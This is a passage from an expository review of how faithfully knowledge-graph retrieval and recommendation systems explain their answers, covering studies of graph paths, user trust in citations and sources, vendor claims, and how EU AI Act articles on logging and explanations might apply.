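Zhu, Xian and colleagues (2021) introduced LOGER in *Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning*. LOGER learns which patterns of relations, called rules, best describe each user's past purchases. It ranks products by the sum of two scores, one from these rules and one from a neural encoder of the graph. A separate network then generates a path from the user that follows the highest-scoring rules. The ranking and the path both use the rules, but the path doesn't produce the ranking or show the encoder's contribution to the score.

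The paper uses "faithfulness" in yet another sense, comparing the rules in the generated paths with those in the user's history. LOGER's paths were closer to that history than those of two rival systems, with a divergence of 0.47 on mobile-phone purchases, compared with 0.53 and 0.56. However, a path can resemble a customer's past behaviour without being the reason for the recommendation.

Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph*, train PEARLM, a small language model whose tokens are users, products, other entities and relations. It starts from a user and generates a path one token at a time, using only connections in the graph. The product at the end of the path is the recommendation, so no second model can replace it.

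Even so, the intermediate steps may matter less than they seem to. Balloccu and colleagues ran PEARLM and an earlier model, PLM, with and without the constraint. The table's quality score, NDCG, is higher when relevant products are nearer the top of the list.

| Model and data | Quality without the constraint | Quality with it | Valid paths without it | Valid paths with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
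| PEARLM, films | 0.45 | 0.44 | 11% | 100% |
| PEARLM, music | 0.60 | 0.59 | 14% | 100% |
| PLM, films | 0.27 | 0.27 | 6% | 100% |
| PLM, music | 0.28 | 0.28 | 10% | 100% |

PEARLM's recommendations were about equally good even when nearly nine in ten of its paths contained a false connection. These are averages, so individual recommendations may have changed. But the results suggest that the model mostly learned which products suit which users, and that the path between them added little.

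The constraint is still worth having, because people are bad at noticing false paths. Balloccu and colleagues showed 164 people explanations of film recommendations, some of which contained errors produced by PLM. Only 23.3% of participants detected the errors.

### An encoder that adds up its nodes

Ex-GraphRAG makes a different part of the system transparent, the graph neural network that produces G-Retriever's vector. Kor Sade and colleagues replace it with a network that computes a term for each node and adds the terms up. When each node has a single text vector, the sum is

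$$z = \sum_j f(\mathbf{x}_j)\, w_j, \qquad w_j = \sum_i \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\,\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the vector for the text of node $j$, and $f$ is a neural network that takes only that vector as input. The weight $w_j$ depends on the node's position. The number of hops between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $d_{ij}$, the number of nodes at that distance from $i$ is $n_{ij}$, and $\rho$ is a learned function that controls how influence changes with distance. Node $j$'s contribution is $f(\mathbf{x}_j)\,w_j$, which the software reads directly from the calculation instead of estimating it by deleting nodes.

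A simple example is a subgraph of three nodes in a line, with made-up values for $f$ and a $\rho$ that returns its input unchanged.

| Node | $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ | $w_j$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafr Kasem | 0.2 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| Borhane Alaouié | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Lebanese | 0.6 | 1.58 | 0.95 |

The contributions add up to 1.47, and Alaouié's is the smallest. But deleting that node disconnects the other two, so their weights both drop to 1 and the total falls to 0.80. The loss of 0.67 is more than three times Alaouié's contribution. An exact contribution therefore describes the calculation that took place, not what would happen without the node, so an auditor still has to delete the node to test whether it is necessary.

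Kor Sade and colleagues compared the encoder with three standard graph networks on STaRK-Prime, a set of biomedical questions, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers. "Single-hop" here means that the retriever searched one hop from its starting nodes, and "multi-hop" means that it searched three.

| Encoder | Single-hop Hits@1 | Multi-hop Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.297 | 0.282 |
| GCN | 0.291 | 0.291 |
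| GIN | 0.292 | 0.341 |
| Ex-GraphRAG | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| Ex-GraphRAG, only the 25 top-scored nodes in the text | 0.257 | 0.212 |

With single-hop retrieval, the transparent Ex-GraphRAG scored 1.2 percentage points below the best standard network. With multi-hop retrieval, the gap was 4.8 points, though Ex-GraphRAG did at least as well as the other two standard networks. Kor Sade and colleagues attribute the gap to the additive design, which can't represent some interactions between nodes. They didn't repeat the training to see how much the scores vary, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

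More surprisingly, the last row shows that accuracy fell by 10% with single-hop retrieval and 28% with multi-hop retrieval when the researchers kept only the 25 nodes with the highest contributions. They attribute the drop to removing "bridge" nodes, such as classes of drugs, which contribute little themselves but connect the important nodes, much as Alaouié connects the film to "Lebanese".

That may be right, but the evidence comes from a close look at one question, about which tablets or capsules act on the protein MAPK1. Three nodes, all proteins, account for about 60% of the encoder's output. The correct answers are medicines, so they must be among the lower-scoring nodes. Cutting the list to 25 nodes could therefore hurt accuracy simply by removing correct answers. Restoring only the bridge nodes, or keeping 25 random nodes as a control, would help tell these explanations apart.

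The contributions explain only the vector, and only until another neural network converts it into the language model's format. In this experiment, as in G-Retriever, the language model also reads the subgraph as text, and the contributions don't show what it took from that text or from its memory. The text may well matter more than the vector, because Di Francesco and colleagues found that the vectors in the original G-Retriever were nearly identical for every question. When Kor Sade and colleagues kept the full text but marked and reordered the top 25 nodes, accuracy hardly changed with single-hop retrieval and fell slightly with multi-hop retrieval.

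Ex-GraphRAG is best suited to debugging. If the encoder gives most of its weight to irrelevant nodes, the developer should look at the encoder's training or at retrieval. If the weights look sensible and the answer is still wrong, the fault is probably in the language model.

### Correct facts with no source to cite

A query can use only the triples in the graph, and real graphs have gaps. Developers can fill the gaps with a language model, but then a trace may end at a triple that nobody can check. Some developers therefore accept a new triple only if a text supports it. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tested that policy in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*.

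The paper that introduced TGComplete used graphs from which 20% or 40% of the critical triples had been deleted at random, so that each proposed triple could be checked against the original graph. Generate-on-Graph filled gaps from the model's memory. TGComplete looked for a passage that supported each proposed triple and left the gap open if it found none.

An exhaustive search of 6,040 Wikipedia articles found no supporting passage for 76% to 96% of the correct triples that the systems added. Kang and colleagues call this a provenance gap. A rule that accepts only supported triples therefore rejects many correct ones. At the higher deletion rate, 24% of the triples that TGComplete rejected on ComplexWebQuestions were correct, as were 50% of those it rejected on WebQSP.

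The size of the gap depends on the search method. Both entities had to appear by name in the same article, and a language model had to classify the text as stating the relation, so a fact spread over two articles or given only in a table would count as unsupported. The gap matters less for GraphRAGProv, which builds its graph from text and so has a passage for every triple. It matters most for large existing graphs such as Freebase, whose facts often have no matching sentence anywhere.

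Rejecting correct triples hardly affected the answers. TGComplete's accuracy wasn't detectably different from Generate-on-Graph's in any of the four settings. Kang and colleagues report that 95% to 97% of correct answers didn't depend on an unsupported triple, though their detailed results give 91.2% for TGComplete on WebQSP. They call the unsupported triples "causally redundant", but they tested only whether the answer was reachable in the graph without them, which doesn't show that the system reached it that way.

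On ComplexWebQuestions, about 30% of both systems' correct answers could not be reached in the graph even with every added triple, so the model must have supplied them itself. Missing triples did so little damage partly because the model could answer without them.

A provenance polynomial is a better way to handle unsupported triples than accepting or rejecting them outright. If $y$ is a nationality triple that a model added from memory, the answer "Lebanese" might have the polynomial $x_1 x_2 + x_1 y$. Setting $y$ to 0 leaves $x_1 x_2$, so the answer can be derived without the added triple. If the polynomial were only $x_1 y$, the system could still answer, but it could tell the user that the answer depends on a triple with no source.

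### When the guarantee is worth its cost

Query execution loses the most coverage. GraphRAGProv returned nothing for 73 of 400 questions, even with the expected answers available to the model. El Amrani and Galárraga cite figures showing that KAG, a system that queries a graph first and falls back on text retrieval, answered from the graph in only 33% of cases on HotpotQA, 34% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18% on MuSiQue. The conditions differ too much for a direct comparison, but KAG's figures are probably closer to what a developer should expect from unprepared documents.

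For some uses this is acceptable. Questions about company registrations or known drug interactions have a limited vocabulary and definite answers, and an empty result is often safer than a guess. A query of this kind could not answer a question about the main themes of a document collection. A developer can also run a query first and use a language model only when the query fails. The guarantee then holds for the answers from the query, provided the display tells the user which kind of answer they are seeing.

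Constrained decoding barely lowers accuracy and removes false triples that most people would miss, so developers who control the model's decoding have little reason not to use it. But an auditor should still test its paths by deletion and replacement, like any others, because the model can still write an answer that differs from the path. A developer could prevent this by having software copy the answer from the end of the path, as PEARLM does with products. F1 on WebQSP fell 16 points when Luo and colleagues dropped their larger model, which gives a rough idea of how much copying the answer might lower performance.

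A developer using a decomposable encoder first needs to find out whether the vector affects the answers. The developer can repeat the test by Di Francesco and colleagues, replacing the vector with one from another question. If the answers stay the same, an exact account of the vector's contents won't help to explain them and doesn't justify even a small loss of accuracy.

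## What vendors claim, users believe and rules require

Companies that sell graph-based systems tend to promise more than the narrow guarantees above. Graphwise, which sells graph databases and a GraphRAG product, advertises "a traceable, reliable source of truth" on its home page, *Automate Knowledge. Trust your AI*. Neo4j calls itself "the knowledge layer that delivers accurate, explainable, and trusted AI" in the menu above Htet's *What is GraphRAG?* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Knowledge graph architecture for enterprise AI* (2026) is an interview with Shan Rizvi, the founder of Thumos Care, which built a medical graph with Neo4j's software. The article credits him with the claim that knowledge graphs give companies "traceable, auditable AI reasoning".

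Graphwise's slogan is about the source of the facts, and means at most that the system retrieves from a source people can check. A company could trace every fact in its graph to a document and still not know which facts an answer came from. Graphwise also advertises "hallucination-free AI applications", which would require a guarantee about the language model's output as well as its input.

Neo4j's term "explainable" could mean that the system retrieved the facts, that they support the answer, or that they produced it. Its GraphRAG package has an option to return the retrieved context. That context shows what the system retrieved and lets a reader check whether it supports the answer, but it does not show whether it produced the answer.

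In the mechanism Rizvi describes, the system follows links through the graph, for example to find every substitute for a truck part whose manufacturer meets several criteria. If a database query does all the filtering and the software displays the resulting list, the facts produced the answer, as in GraphRAGProv. But if a language model reads the list and writes a recommendation, the record of the search shows only what the model received. Rizvi calls following links "critical to reasoning" but doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

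### Citations added after the answer

Users trust answers more when they come with sources, even sources that played no part in producing the answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers without retrieval. For some participants, software searched Google for pages that matched the finished answer and displayed one or five of them as citations. Others saw random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

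In a study by Ding and colleagues, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, they estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. These citations could not have produced the answers, because the software looked them up afterwards. A path that a system finds after answering might well raise trust in the same way.

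The evidence on random citations is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. The abstract describes this as an increase in trust, but the paper doesn't test that difference directly. Judging from the number and spread of the ratings, the standard error is about 0.11, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

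Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Each participant read nine answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines, and rated them on a seven-point scale for accuracy, completeness and three similar qualities. The answers were worded the same in every group. Adding references raised average trust by 0.09 points, a statistically clear but small effect. Highlighting uncertain statements lowered it by 0.16 points, so marking doubtful triples in a path might reduce trust by more than showing the path had raised it.

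Li and Aral also made some references invalid and found no significant effect on trust. They conclude that references increase trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". However, they replaced only one link per answer, using a broken link for five questions and a link to an irrelevant page for two. The estimated effect was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.014, so an invalid link might still have cancelled about half the gain from references. The result shows that participants mostly failed to react to one bad link, but not how they would react if every link were bad.

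### Do sources help people catch errors?

Trust ratings don't show whether people accept wrong answers, but Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses included an explanation (a few sentences of supporting detail), and some included links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

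| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone reduced agreement by ten percentage points, while explanations alone increased it. But participants still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources. They were also more confident in their own final answers to those questions, averaging 5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 when Theta gave only an answer.

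A graph path is a short list of supporting facts, like Theta's explanations, and its triples can link to documents, like the sources. If users respond to paths as they did to those explanations and sources, a path without links could make them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Developers who display paths should therefore link each triple to a readable source wherever one exists.

Those links help only if people open them, and the available figures on how often they do vary widely. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including their visits to Google pages with an AI summary. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew's figure for how often they clicked a link in the summary.

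| Source of data | What counted as checking | Share of answers or visits | Share of people who checked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking a source | 26% | 39% |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation to see its web address | 10% | 42% |
| Pew Research Center | Clicking a link in Google's AI summary | 1% | – |

The Pew figure is probably the best guide to everyday behaviour, because the experiments asked people to evaluate answers. Not checking isn't always a mistake, since many searches are trivial. Confidence may also keep people from checking. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of explanations for retrieval-augmented answers, found that some participants dismissed or overlooked explanations when they felt confident in their knowledge of the topic.

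Checking sources seemed to help in the Theta experiment. When Theta was wrong and had supplied sources, participants who clicked one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Part of the gap may reflect differences between people who click and people who don't. Most answers from participants who clicked were still wrong, although most of the sources were accurate and relevant.

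### What people make of graph paths

There is less research on graph displays. Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, watched 14 professionals use LinkQ, a system in which a language model turns a question into a database query. LinkQ displays the query as a diagram, shows which stage of the process it has reached, and lists the results in a table. The participants all had some experience with knowledge graphs and language models. The researchers told them that LinkQ made mistakes, demonstrated one, and deliberately included questions that it tended to get wrong.

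Several participants trusted LinkQ too much. When it answered that *Gladiator* had won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 2023, one person remembered that the film was old but guessed that its recent sequel might explain the date. When it wrongly reported no security vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, another reasoned that Chrome was well supported and probably had none. Participants who knew graphs well inspected the diagram carefully but tended to believe the result if the query matched their expectations. Before running the query, one was certain that the answer would be right.

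LinkQ's diagram accurately shows how the database reached its result, so these users had a causally faithful trace of the database step. They still missed errors, because they had to notice for themselves when the query didn't match the question or the graph lacked the data. Li and colleagues suspect that the displays made people overconfident. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that used LinkQ without the displays.

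One participant trusted LinkQ more than ChatGPT because LinkQ's answer "isn't coming from its training". That is correct for LinkQ's table of results, but it would often be wrong for a GraphRAG system that gives triples to a language model, even though the two systems' screens could look much alike.

In the recommender study by Balloccu and colleagues, few people noticed errors in film recommendations. Participants generally rated paths, including those with errors, higher for transparency and trust than simpler explanations, such as one based on a similar user's viewing.

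People also seem unable to tell which paths influenced a model by judging how useful the paths look. *SalKG* (2021) describes a model that uses graph paths to answer commonsense questions, with a score for how much each path affected its prediction. Annotators rated the usefulness of the paths with the highest, middle and lowest scores for each question. The average ratings were similar, with the middle group rated slightly higher than the other two.

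None of these studies tests whether users mistake a record of retrieval for an explanation of the answer. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing people the *Kafr Kasem* answer with its two triples and asking whether the system could have answered without them and whether correcting one would change the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) assigns separate groups to different displays, such as a reasoning trace, a summary or the answer alone. A study of paths could similarly label the triples "facts retrieved" for one group and "why the system answered this" for another. If both groups gave the same replies, a more careful label would not be enough to prevent the misunderstanding.

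### What the EU AI Act requires

Most question-answering systems, including one that answers questions about film directors, fall outside the strictest rules of the EU's AI Act. Those rules cover "high-risk" systems, many of which appear in a list of uses called Annex III. One such use is helping a public authority decide who is eligible for benefits. Suppose a benefits office uses a GraphRAG system that tells an official to refuse an application and displays two triples:

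- (Applicant, savings, €12,000)
- (Benefit, savings limit, €10,000)

Three articles of the Act are relevant to this display. The table describes them as they were adopted in 2024, and its last two columns are an interpretation, not settled law.

| Article | What it requires | Would a retrieval log be enough? | Does it require an account of what determined the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Largely, if the log also covers other relevant events | No |
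| 13, transparency | The organisation using the system can interpret its output and use it appropriately | No | Not for each output, but the instructions must not leave users with a false idea of what the path means |
| 86, individual explanations | A person whom a decision seriously affects can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Partly, and how far is unclear |

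Traceability in Article 12 means being able to reconstruct events. The article's most detailed provision covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the database searched and the input that led to a match, so they are essentially retrieval logs. For the benefits system, a list of triples alone probably wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show that the model had answered after retrieval failed. The developer should also record failed searches, the final prompt, the output and the model version.

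Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions for the organisation that uses the system. Where applicable, these cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and how to collect and interpret its logs. If the instructions made the untested claim that the two triples were the reason for the recommendation, an official could misinterpret the output. It would be more defensible to state that the display shows facts the model received and that other facts may have influenced its output. The developer could also report how often recommendations changed in tests that replaced the displayed facts.

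Article 86 concerns the office's decision, which may not be the same as the model's output. If the official checked the savings figure and applied the limit independently, the two triples could adequately describe the main elements of the decision. The office would also have to explain that a system had recommended refusal and what the official did with the recommendation. If the official just accepted it, the main elements of the decision are harder to separate from whatever determined the output. The article doesn't specify a causal test, but an explanation that named savings would be hard to call meaningful if the refusal depended on a different fact.

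The first two articles don't yet apply to such a system. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12 and 13, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Both Cuatrecasas and *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, give December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems in Annex III. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect.

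Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the sections that Cuatrecasas lists. Unless another part of the amendment postponed it, it has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's original general application date. But it may have little practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the amendment postponed the rules for classifying them.

### When a supporting path is enough

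Someone who asks about the director of *Kafr Kasem* usually wants to know where he is from, not how a language model works. If both triples are true and "Lebanese" follows from them, the answer is right however the model reached it. A mathematical proof is likewise valid even if its author first guessed the theorem. *Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks* (2023) applies this standard in a user study in which crowdworkers saw an answer with its evidence and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The paper argues that the explanations "serve their purpose" if users can decide easily.

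A path attached afterwards can also be useful corroboration. If the model's answer that Alaouié is Lebanese came from its training and a separately compiled graph contains the same fact, the user has two sources, though the second adds less if both took the fact from the same Wikipedia article. Checking support takes much less work than testing causes. A reader can look up two facts in a minute, while an auditor may need dozens of model calls and still be unable to tell what produced an overdetermined answer. The Theta experiment supports this argument too, since sources helped some people reject wrong answers without showing them how Theta worked.

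This argument is convincing for many everyday questions, but it depends on readers being able and willing to check the displayed facts, and on those facts being enough to settle the question. A path might correctly show that a drug treats a patient's disease but omit that it is dangerous with another drug the patient takes. The recommendation could then be wrong even though every triple in the path is true. To catch such an error, the reader needs to know what else is in the graph, whether or not the model used it.

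### When the cause matters

A developer who wants to fix a wrong answer needs to know what caused it. Some LinkQ users couldn't tell whether the graph or the language model had caused a query to fail, and the two faults need different repairs. A path that supports a wrong answer can also lead the developer to the wrong repair, since correcting an outdated triple won't help if the model still gives the old answer it learned in training.

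The same uncertainty makes it hard to predict what a correction will do. Correcting a well-known fact often puts the graph in conflict with the model's memory, and in Dell'Oro's experiments the model didn't always follow the graph in such conflicts. The model might follow a true correction more often than it followed the false answers in those experiments, but an editor would have to rerun the question to check. The model is unlikely to have memorized the applicant's savings. The greater risk there is a second copy of the figure, such as an old letter in the prompt that still gives the savings as €12,000.

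Contesting a decision is the hardest case. If the savings limit is absolute and the applicant really has €12,000, the refusal is correct whatever the model relied on. The two triples are a good explanation here because the applicant can contest the refusal by showing that the figure is wrong, and the official can check that without studying the model.

But suppose the office can waive the limit in cases of hardship, and the system recommends against a waiver. The retrieved records might also include the applicant's nationality or an old dispute with the office. If one of these influenced the recommendation, the savings triples would not show the reason that the applicant most needs to challenge. The applicant could spend an appeal arguing about savings while an unlawful reason went unnoticed. To test whether nationality had an influence, the office could change only the nationality in the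 saved prompt, run the model several times with each version, and compare the recommendations. A complete log preserves the prompt needed for this test, but someone still has to run it.
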